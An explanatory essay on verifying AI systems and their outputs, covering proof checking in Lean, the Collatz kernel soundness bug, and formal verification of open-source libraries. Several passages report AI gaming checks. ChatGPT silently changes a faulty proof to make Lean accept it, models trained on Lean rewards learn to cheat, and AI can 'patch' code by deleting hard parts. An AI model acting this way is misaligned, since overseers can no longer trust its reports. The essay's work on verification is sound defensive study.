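# Verifying AI instead of trusting it: what can be checked and what cannot yet be checked

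## What it means to verify an AI system instead of trusting it

Verifying an AI system means testing a claim about it against evidence, so that a person can accept or reject the claim without having to trust the system or the company behind it. Most people who use AI today rely on trust instead. When they send a question to a model hosted on a company's computers, they have only the company's word for which model wrote the answer and how the company trained it, and often no quick way to tell whether the answer is correct. A regulator is often in much the same position, as is a government trying to tell whether a rival is keeping to an agreement.

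Several fields offer stronger evidence than the company's word. Mathematicians and programmers use software that checks every step of a proof. Cryptographers can prove that a computation ran as claimed. Other methods involve repeating the computation, running it inside special sealed chips or sending in auditors. These methods vary enormously in the resources they require and in what they establish. Many depend on the fact that checking a piece of work can take far less effort than doing it.

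### Why checking can be easier than producing

Someone can factor 2,021 by dividing it by each prime in turn. The first thirteen primes leave a remainder, and the fourteenth, 43, divides it exactly to give 47. Someone who already has 43 and 47 can check them with a single multiplication. The gap between the work of finding and checking an answer widens quickly as the numbers grow. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking a proposed answer takes a split second, while finding one is practically impossible.

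The *prover* makes a claim and supplies evidence for it. In this example, the claim is that 2,021 is not prime, and the evidence is its factors, 43 and 47. The *verifier*, a person or a program, tests the evidence and accepts or rejects the claim. A check is *sound* if false claims fail it. The claim that 2,017 is not prime would fail because no two smaller whole numbers multiply to 2,017. A check is *complete* if true claims pass when the prover proves them honestly. Many practical checks are sound only with a stated probability. If one random test catches a false claim half the time, twenty independent tests will all miss it about once in a million.

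The *specification* is the exact statement under test. Suppose the verifier asks only for two whole numbers whose product is 2,021. Then 1 and 2,021 pass. The arithmetic is correct, but the result doesn't show whether 2,021 is prime, because the specification left out the requirement that both numbers be greater than 1. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for a pass to show that the specification is met. Here, that is a calculator and a person who can read its display.

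Many tasks are no easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it helps people takes years. In an extreme case from theory, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can decide for every program whether it stops.

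That last result is less serious than it sounds, because a verifier can send back any unclear program and demand a version with a proof attached. Provers in some fields already work this way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) gives an example from convex optimisation, where a solver can supply a "dual certificate" that lets a checker confirm that no better solution exists without repeating the search. Wei similarly notes that once somebody has written an answer key or a good set of test cases, every later check is easy. So people partly create the asymmetry, but it can also disappear. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen models, coding agents no longer find it difficult to produce complex candidate programs, and checking them reliably has become the harder job.

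### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A person who wants to "verify the AI" may want any of five things:

1. The answer is right.
2. The answer came from the stated model.
3. The developer trained that model as stated.
4. The model behaves acceptably in general.
5. Nobody is running undeclared systems.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes similar distinctions for agreements between states. It distinguishes checking that models and outputs were produced as claimed, checking that models have the required properties, and checking that no large-scale computing goes undeclared. People tend to cite evidence for one of these claims as if it settled another, and a medical example shows why it doesn't.

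A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a hosted model whether it is safe to add ibuprofen for a sore knee. The model's reply is no, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. A pharmacist looks up the interaction and confirms that the answer is right.

The pharmacist still does not know which model wrote the answer. The hospital may be paying for a large model while the provider sends some questions to a cheaper one, which could easily have answered this question correctly too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible swaps, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family and a retrained variant of the advertised model. A provider can also swap models for only a fraction of requests, in which case, *API-TAIL* (2026) notes, no single response reveals the swap.

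Suppose the provider now supplies a cryptographic proof that the advertised model produced the reply. The proof shows that the text came from a particular set of *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine what a model computes. It doesn't show whether the reply is correct or how the weights were produced. If the developer says that it trained the model on vetted clinical literature and excluded patient records, the proof can neither confirm nor refute that claim.

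The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that even exact knowledge of the training data does not settle how a model will behave, because the training procedure and the computing environment also shape the result. Nobody can tell from a list of clinical papers what the model will say to a patient who misspells the drug, or who mentions it forty messages into a conversation about gardening. A claim that the model behaves acceptably in general covers every input it may receive, and testers try only some of them.

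Even a convincing answer on that point would cover only one model. The same company could be running another, untested and unannounced, in a different building. Inspecting the declared systems cannot confirm that no undeclared ones exist, though finding a single undeclared machine would refute that claim. Even a carefully trained and well-tested model, running exactly as advertised, can still get the warfarin question wrong.

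### Where the idea comes from

Long before anyone hosted a language model, programmers worried that their checks could be subverted. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, described an attack on the compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the binary instructions a machine runs. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration that recognised the compiler's own source code and reinserted both tricks. After compiling this version once and installing the binary, he could delete the tampering from the source, and every later compiler built from the clean source would still carry it. Reading the source code could not reveal the attack, and Thompson suggested that it may matter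 more to trust the people who wrote the software.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to detect the "trusting trust" attack with a second, independent compiler. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output bit for bit with the suspect binary. The second compiler may have faults of its own, as long as they don't affect this process. A match means that the binary does what its source code describes, but someone still has to read the source.

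George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) requires the supplier of a program to prove that it is safe. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, and the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program and the policy, the receiver derives a logical formula whose truth guarantees safety, then checks that the proof establishes this formula. If an attacker tampers with the program or the proof, the check usually fails, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe. The receiver doesn't need a signature or any trust in the supplier, but it must trust a simple proof-checking program and the soundness of its own policy.

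Necula's worked example also shows how much the specification matters. The program was a short, hand-written routine that added up the integers in a list. The policy required it to read only permitted memory and return an integer, so a routine that always returned zero would satisfy it.

Nick Szabo's *Trusted Third Parties Are Security Holes* (2001) draws attention to the cost of relying on trusted parties. Designers of security protocols tended to assume a "trusted third party" wherever the mathematics could not secure the protocol by itself. Szabo had helped build one such party, a certificate authority, which is a company that vouches for identities online. It was by far the most expensive part of the system. Certificates cost users several hundred dollars, while the security software cost a few dollars. Szabo advised designers to work out early what each trusted third party must do and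 what it will cost, then design the protocol to rely on it as little as possible. But Szabo thought no protocol could avoid such assumptions entirely.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, applied this thinking to AI companies. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately much looser than Necula's, because little of what matters about a company's conduct can be proved mathematically. Their proposals include outside audits, bounties for finding faults, audit trails, secure chips and precise measurement of computing power. They compare the goal with aviation, where passengers rely on technology, law and institutions, and pay little attention to the manufacturer's publicity.

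They also concede that some important claims cannot be verified at all. Among the promises they list, an outsider could in principle test whether a company follows its stated rules for using data. But nobody can test a promise to "act in a way that aligns with society's interests" until someone specifies what would count as breaking it.

### Checking one's own system and checking someone else's

Verification can mean checking one's own AI system or checking someone else's, and much confusion about what it can do comes from using one word for both. In the 2025 talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Robert Trager, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, separates the two by who controls the system. A developer that checks its own model can open every file, repeat any run and, in Trager's phrase, ask the system what it was doing last night. An outsider sees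 what the developer chooses to show, so it faces all of the developer's technical problems and must also work out whether the evidence can be trusted. For example, if a company reports that its model passed a safety test, its own engineers know which model they tested, but a rival government has to establish that the tested model is the one now in use and that the company didn't run the test fifty times and report the best result.

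Trager cares about outsiders because of competition. Developers often trade safety against performance, for instance when deciding how long to test a product before release. If they all get a better safety technique, they may use it to go faster, which leaves the world less safe than the technique made possible. Each might hold back if it could see the others doing the same. The historical record offers some support for this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War widened the range of realistic deals and eventually enabled the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces. Such deals also need somebody willing to act when a violation is detected.

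### Secrecy as an excuse

A party that does not want inspectors will usually say that inspection would expose its secrets, and often this is true. Model weights are valuable and easy to copy, and Harack and colleagues consider the tension between transparency and security the central political obstacle to some agreements. The forum essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* makes the boldest case against accepting secrecy as an excuse. It argues that a checking mechanism can examine the secret and disclose only whether a claim about it is true. Once such a mechanism demonstrably protects everything a company or government may legitimately hide, the essay argues, refusing to use it amounts to a confession.

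The essay's best example comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, which used to say that they could not prove they held their customers' money without exposing private accounts. A method called proof of reserves mostly solves this problem. The exchange computes a short fingerprint of each customer's balance, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating this until one remains, which it publishes. Each customer can then confirm that their own balance was included in the total by checking a short chain of fingerprints, about twenty for a million customers. The exchange separately shows that it holds enough assets to match the total. Kraken adopted this method, but FTX did not, and by the time it collapsed in 2022 it had spent billions of dollars of customer deposits.

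A second example concerns nuclear warheads. In 2014, researchers at Princeton demonstrated a way to check whether a test warhead matches a reference warhead by passing neutrons through both, without measuring the secret design of either. This is a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier of a claim and reveals nothing else.

These cases show that secrecy is not always a good reason to refuse verification, but they are much easier than most questions about AI. One commenter on the essay doubts that a cloud provider could in practice prove in zero knowledge that it had not trained on a customer's data, because the proof would have to cover far more material than a proof of account balances. The essay also acknowledges that a prover who picks the data for inspection can pick flattering data. Refusal suggests that a party has something to hide only to the extent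 that honest parties would have agreed, and an honest company with cautious security staff may well refuse an unproven mechanism.

### Who verifies the verifier?

Another limitation of the warhead test is that it shows only that two objects match. Somebody must still establish that the reference warhead is real. Every method described so far also requires trusting something. Necula's receiver relies on its proof checker, and Wheeler's defender relies on the second compiler. A common proposal for AI models is *attestation*, a signed statement about how a model was made or what code a machine is running. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) warns that this moves trust from the model to whoever signs, so an attacker who takes over the signing system can issue valid attestations for a poisoned model.

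One response is to verify the checking program itself. In *The Ouroboros of ZK*, Firsov and Livshits argue for machine-checked proofs that the programs that verify zero-knowledge proofs are correct. This shrinks the trusted computing base, but the machine-checked proofs also need a checker, which can have bugs. In 2026, even the kernel of the proof assistant Lean, the small program that accepts or rejects proofs, turned out to have some.

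The objection is correct that verification always leaves something to be trusted, but some things deserve more trust than others. A short program that anyone may read, and that strangers have spent years trying to break, is more trustworthy than the unsupported word of a company with money at stake.

How the remaining trust is arranged matters as much as how much remains. Suppose a check has three components, each with a 1% chance of being compromised. If any one of them can ruin the check, the risk is about 3%. If an attacker must compromise all three, and they are independent, the risk falls to one in a million. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* relies on the second arrangement, answering the objection with several separate mechanisms, open code and devices that reveal tampering. The weak point is independence, because if three checking programs were built with the same compromised compiler,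 it could compromise all of them, as in Thompson's attack.

This is why "trust-minimised" is a better word than "trustless", which cryptocurrency enthusiasts made popular. In November 2025, in a post quoted by the news site Bitcoinist, Szabo wrote that real cryptocurrencies "are not trustless — they are trust-minimized", and pointed to their exposure to legal attack. "Trust-minimised" gives readers a reason to ask what trust remains, whereas "trustless" suggests there is none. In a 2001 essay, Szabo passed on a blunt way to answer that question from the computer scientists Alan Karp and Mark Miller, among others, which is to replace "trusts" with "is vulnerable to". For example, a hospital that trusts a chip maker's attestation is vulnerable to the chip maker.

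## Machine-checked proofs of mathematical answers

Mathematical answers can undergo an unusually strong test of correctness. A mathematician writes a statement in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, and an AI supplies a proof. Lean's kernel then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. The test is the same whether the proof came from an amateur, a professor or a language model.

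Until recently, writing a machine-checked proof took so much labour that few mathematicians tried it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) treats it as an ordinary part of research and gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier AI model can follow. For Taylor, Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that Lean's kernel has already checked.

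### How Lean checks a proof

Programming languages sort values into types. For example, 12 is a whole number and "twelve" is a piece of text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics by treating a statement such as "12 is even" as a type whose values are the statement's proofs. Proving the statement means producing a value of that type, and a computer can check the proof mechanically by confirming that the value has that type.

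In Lean, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even is a function. It takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. For example, given 12 and a proof that 12 is a multiple of 4, it returns a proof that 12 is even. If someone supplies a proof that 12 is a multiple of 3 instead, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. A long proof contains an enormous number of such steps, and the kernel checks them all.

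Authors write short commands instead of spelling out every step, and a part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a complete proof. The elaborator is large and complicated, but its mistakes should do no harm, because the kernel checks its output. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean provisionally accept the unfinished proof and print a warning.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean starts from the rules of its logic and three standard axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes earlier work comparing this foundation with ZFC, the set theory that most mathematicians use as theirs. That work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when ZFC with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" is too. These cardinals are infinities too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Bresolin and Mamino prove a closer match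 for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Any such statement has a proof in Lean exactly when it has one in that extended set theory. Someone who accepts the set theory therefore has little reason to worry about Lean's logic, but these results don't cover the software that implements it.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a prominent advocate of Lean, estimates in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that around 45% of them came with some Lean code, though the post also gives a count of 290, which would be 40%. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

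It is tempting to conclude that the papers with code must be correct. It is also tempting to dismiss the code, since Lean has had bugs and AI systems sometimes cheat. Buzzard thinks that the code is valuable evidence once somebody has answered four questions about it, which also appear in Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
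3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

When Buzzard wrote the post in November, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the OpenAI papers. He had no reason to expect any of the papers to fail.

### Is it the right statement?

Fermat's Last Theorem rules out solutions to aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

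Lean compiles a false statement as long as it is properly formed, but no proof of it will compile. The error therefore shows up when every attempt to prove the statement fails.

Errors that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the author remembers to exclude zero but mistypes the condition on n, so that it must be both at least 3 and less than 3. The statement is now true only because it applies to no numbers, and an AI could prove it in a line or two. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but it would not be a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, even if it were announced as one.

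A mathematician who knows Lean can spot either mistake in two lines of code, but many statements depend on far more code. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to define its terms. The company Axiom had announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern.

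Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that Axiom's statement is correct. If a faulty definition left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. But a definition so loose that almost any group satisfies it would make the theorem easier to prove, so someone still has to read those 5,600 lines.

In the LessWrong essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), two formal-methods specialists who sign themselves Max and Thomas say mathematicians should treat new formal definitions as warily as they would treat new axioms. That would slow down a field that is trying to move quickly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they object to calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible. They expect a badly run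 effort to waste resources at best, and more probably to do lasting damage.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem at all. Buzzard found this for about 38 of the OpenAI results with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved these main theorems. It released the code to accompany the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some of the formalisations were unfinished.

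### Does the code compile?

Lean's kernel checks a proof only when someone compiles the code, so until then a folder of Lean files is only a claim to have a proof. Compiling is routine for most projects, but it was not for Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which runs to 13 million lines.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it. Buzzard put the code in a sandbox, an isolated area where it could do no damage, because AI-written code could in principle delete files on the machine that compiles it. The computer soon ran out of memory. Buzzard told Anthropic that no endorsement was possible without seeing the code compile. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled there.

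In this case the verifier had to borrow the prover's equipment. This is a minor weakness, because anybody with enough money can rent a machine of the same size and repeat the check. But it shows that a proof described as checkable by anyone may be checkable only by people with access to a very large computer.

### Does the code prove that statement?

A reader may see the right theorem in a file that compiles and still be mistaken about what Lean has checked. Lean lets authors extend the language, which is convenient for mathematicians who want their own notation. But as Max and Thomas point out, an author can also redefine the commands that declare theorems, so that a line that looks like an ordinary theorem means something entirely different.

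An author could also mislead a reader by adding an axiom that assumes the hard part of a theorem, or all of it, and letting the kernel check the rest. Extra axioms are not always dishonest. Rute (2025), writing in Lean's discussion forum, could imagine a good proof that assumes an important known result because formalising it would be too much work, but warned that "every axiom makes the proof twice as hard to trust".

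Lean's developers therefore recommend different checks for different authors. In Lean's reference manual, they distinguish honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead the user or exploit bugs. They put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For honest proofs, the blue double check marks that appear beside a proved theorem in the editor are enough. According to an earlier edition, relying on those marks also means trusting whoever wrote each imported library.

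Lean's check marks can be wrong. Marc Ilunga of the security firm Trail of Bits published a screenshot of a tiny, nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue check marks beside it. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Ilunga traces the problem to a function that cuts up text. The kernel's reasoning was not at fault, and Lean's developers have fixed the function.

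For proofs that might be malicious, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. Someone the reader trusts writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement with a gap where the proof should go. The AI's proof goes in a separate "solution" file. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox and exports the result as plain data, then checks that it proves the challenge statement using only the axioms permitted in its settings, normally the three standard ones. Because the exported file holds only data, no program hidden in the solution can run during this check. A person still has to make sure that the challenge file contains the right statement.

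### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even with a correct statement and careful use of comparator, users still have to trust the kernel, which accepted a false proof in July 2026.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception. On 25 July, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI assistance. It contained no gaps, and it was accepted by both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

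In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained that the official kernel was missing a check in its handling of nested inductive types. An inductive type is one whose values are built from smaller values of the same type, as a family tree is built from smaller family trees. In a nested inductive type, those smaller values are inside another structure, such as a list. Nanoda made that check, but the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug in how it verified a different kind of expression. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs.

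The trick made the kernel accept a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the method used nothing specific to Collatz and could equally have "proved" the conjecture. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to its essentials and reported the bug. The developers had a fix ready within an hour. According to Lean's release notes for 28 July, comparator did not protect against this bug when used with the official kernel alone.

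Two independent programs can fail on the same proof more easily than the earlier calculation suggests. That calculation, in which independent checks with a 1% risk each combine to a tiny risk, applies to random failures, but a prover looking for weaknesses can construct one proof that exploits a bug in each checker. The remaining protection is the difficulty of finding two bugs at once. Kumar believes that the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug, which the developers had already fixed. Anyone running the current version of nanoda would have caught the false proof.

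### Small kernels or several kernels?

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, took the Collatz case as evidence of a mistake in Lean's design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and that more may turn up, but argues that Lean's kernel contains far too much. Systems such as HOL Light start with a little basic logic and use it to construct features like inductive types outside the kernel. This is tedious, but a mistake in the construction cannot introduce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was.

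Paulson also objects to storing complete proofs for other programs to recheck. In the older design of Isabelle and HOL Light, a theorem is a protected kind of value that only the kernel's own rules can create. If the value exists, the kernel must have checked each step, so the system doesn't need to keep the whole proof in memory. Paulson compares Lean's approach of storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding after a breakdown that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed.

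In a June 2026 presentation, the Lean project had explained that it wants several kernels because a disagreement between independent kernels about a proof can expose a bug that neither would reveal alone. After the Collatz case, de Moura argued that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date, because it took two distinct bugs to defeat it. As new evidence, he cited a search for more bugs that Lean's developers had carried out with the help of Daniel Selsam of OpenAI and an AI specialised in cybersecurity. The AI found several other programming mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

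This partly answers Paulson, although researchers were deliberately hunting for these bugs, which were not errors in a proof that people had believed. Storing the proof also helps when its author may be hostile, because the kernel can check it as plain data in a separate process, away from any program the author wrote. Systems of the older design rely on their programming language to stop the rest of the program from tampering with the protected values, so that language becomes part of the trusted computing base.

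Paulson has the stronger case about what the kernel should contain. Each feature built into it is another place for a fatal mistake, and the Collatz bug is an example. Paulson advises people who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, or preferably Candle, a version of HOL Light that its developers have formally verified. But switching systems could require a mathematician like Taylor, who chose Lean for Mathlib, to rebuild definitions that experts have already checked. The new kernel might be safer, but errors in the rebuilt definitions might make it more likely that the mathematician proves the wrong statement.

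### From the August bug hunt to verified kernels

The Collatz bug was one of several. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's publication, Lean's developers had released a fix for another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel, so comparator users were safe, according to the release notes. Lean 4.33.0 followed on 10 August with a dozen changes to the kernel. According to its release notes, two of the bugs, including the Collatz one, could affect people who used comparator without a second checker.

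De Moura published a postmortem of the wider bug hunt on 24 August. Three weeks later, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three soundness issues that, according to its release notes, were found through adversarial testing with AI. AI had made machine-checked proofs easy to produce, and it was now finding faults in the checker faster than people ever had.

In October, Lean's developers responded with con-leche, the first Lean kernel that is itself written in Lean and comes with a proof of consistency (De Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets in which all the accepted statements hold. A contradiction has no such model, so a programming mistake like the one behind the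 Collatz case cannot lead con-leche to accept one, as long as the program runs as written.

The extra assurance does little to slow checking. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

Trusting the proof still means trusting the set theory whose consistency it assumes. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The result also relies on the official kernel, which checked con-leche's proof. This is awkward because that kernel's bugs were the reason for building con-leche, but readers can have other kernels check the proof as well.

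The remaining risk is in the compiler and supporting software that turn con-leche into a running program. To reduce it, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a programming language with a separate compiler, then used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking method. Lean's and Rust's compilers are very unlikely to have exactly the same fault, so running both programs protects against either compiler failing. Wheeler's use of a second compiler relied on the same reasoning.

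Lean now comes with the external kernels con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. De Moura expected the verification of lean4lean itself to be complete within months. The command "lake check --paranoid" runs all four on a project alongside the official kernel. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, but one recent project has more than 50 million, and Lean users are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura acknowledges that the current approach to external kernels cannot handle developments of that size. The largest AI-written proofs, which no person is likely to read in full, are therefore the hardest to check with several kernels.

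Max and Thomas, who wrote the essay on soundness bugs, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will soon fool the experts. Max bets that within a year, somebody will publish a false AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and draws the attention of at least two experienced Lean programmers, but that nobody exposes for at least 48 hours. Max reasons that AI companies train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, and that models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. Thomas also expects AI systems to find more bugs but thinks the community will notice. Kumar's false proof was easy to expose, for instance by writing its malformed definition out as ordinary Lean code, which immediately produced an error. Thomas is less confident that the community would notice a small trick buried in millions of lines of code, or a subtly wrong statement.

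### When the prose and the Lean code differ

Mathematicians still publish proofs in ordinary prose. When a paper comes with a Lean formalisation, the kernel has usually checked something other than the paper, though readers may think it checked the paper itself. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up" in finite time. OpenAI published a prose paper and Lean code, which contain different proofs.

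Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They argue that a successful Lean check does not guarantee that the prose proof is right, but they do not claim that this prose proof is wrong.

In a school-level example, Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a Lean version of a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT switched to the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and returned a valid proof. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

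AI systems are likely to make such repairs because of how they produce these translations. The system drafts a Lean proof, submits it, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step checks whether the proof's reasoning still matches the prose. If the prose contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from the prose.

One lemma in the Navier–Stokes paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives in terms of an input function. The published version needs m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version is slightly weaker, needing m + 5 because it sums an infinite series differently. The published and Lean versions of an estimate involving the fluid's pressure also differ, in both the final bound and the method of proof.

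The difference doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true. The functions in that lemma are smooth, so they have as many derivatives as needed, and the weaker version can still be used to prove the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the stronger lemma in another paper is relying on a claim that, as far as Bastounis and colleagues could find, Lean has never checked. They conclude that the prose needs the same peer review as any other proof.

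They also argue that a fully faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, because resolving an ambiguity can require solving an arbitrarily hard mathematical problem. That result is about handling every possible text, but the reader of one paper can ask its author what an ambiguous sentence means, much as a verifier can send back an unclear program.

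A more practical remedy is to ask Buzzard's question about matching statements for every lemma in a paper, not only the main theorem. This would have caught both Navier–Stokes mismatches. It would miss cases where the Lean code proves the same lemma by a different route, but in those cases the lemma would at least be true.

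## Machine-checked proofs about software and rule-bound decisions

Proof assistants can also check claims about computer programs, such as the claim that a program never crashes. Testers can run a program on only some of its inputs, but a proof can cover all of them.

### How to prove a program correct

Proving a program correct involves four parts. The model describes mathematically what a programming language or a processor does with each instruction. The specification states what the program should achieve. The proof shows that the program, run as the model describes, always meets the specification. A checker, such as Lean or the older proof assistant Rocq, confirms every step of the proof.

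A program can sort numbers by starting with an empty list and inserting each number in its proper place. The empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order, so the final list is in order however many numbers there are. In a proof assistant, most of the work would go into proving from the program's actual code that each insertion keeps the list in order.

This proof shows only that the sorting program's output is in order. If the specification requires nothing more, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also passes. Requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input would still let a program turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, so the specification must also require each number to appear as many times as it does in the input. Even then, it may be incomplete. A clinic that sorts its waiting list by urgency probably wants equally urgent patients to stay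 in order of arrival, but a program that shuffles them would still meet the specification.

A proof's model of how a program runs can also be wrong. Jon Bentley's book *Programming Pearls* argues step by step that binary search, a quick way to find an item in a sorted list, is correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that it had failed on very long lists for about nine years. Bentley's argument treated integers as unlimited, but Java's standard integers stop at about 2.1 billion, so when the program added two positions in the list, the sum could come out negative.

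### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

Proofs about real software used to be rare because they took so much labour. The best-known one covers seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). seL4 took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), published in October, describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Writing a specification for each library by hand would have been slow, so the project reused tests that the libraries' developers already had. A *fuzz harness* is a small program that feeds random data to a library to see whether it crashes. Lim and colleagues explain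 how the project turned each harness into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V processors, with extra checks that make the program crash if it misuses memory.
2. The system adds formal models of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the statement that this program never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
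4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the patched program.

An obvious way for an AI to cheat in step 4 is to "patch" a library by deleting whatever is hard to prove. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

Each theorem shows that the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without misusing memory or failing one of the harness's own checks. This holds for every response from the operating system that the model allows. Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness may compress data, decompress it and compare the result with the original. Proving that this harness never fails also proves that decompression recovers the original data.

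The project covered 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) mentions a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and a more ambitious proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software conforms to the published standard for the format.

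Lim and colleagues list three things that users of the crash proofs must still trust:

- The harness and the theorem express what people mean by "correct".
- The models of RISC-V and of single-threaded Linux programs match real processors and real Linux.
- Rocq's checker is sound, and so are the compiler, operating system and hardware it runs on.

The proofs themselves typically run to about 600,000 lines each, and people hardly need to look at them.

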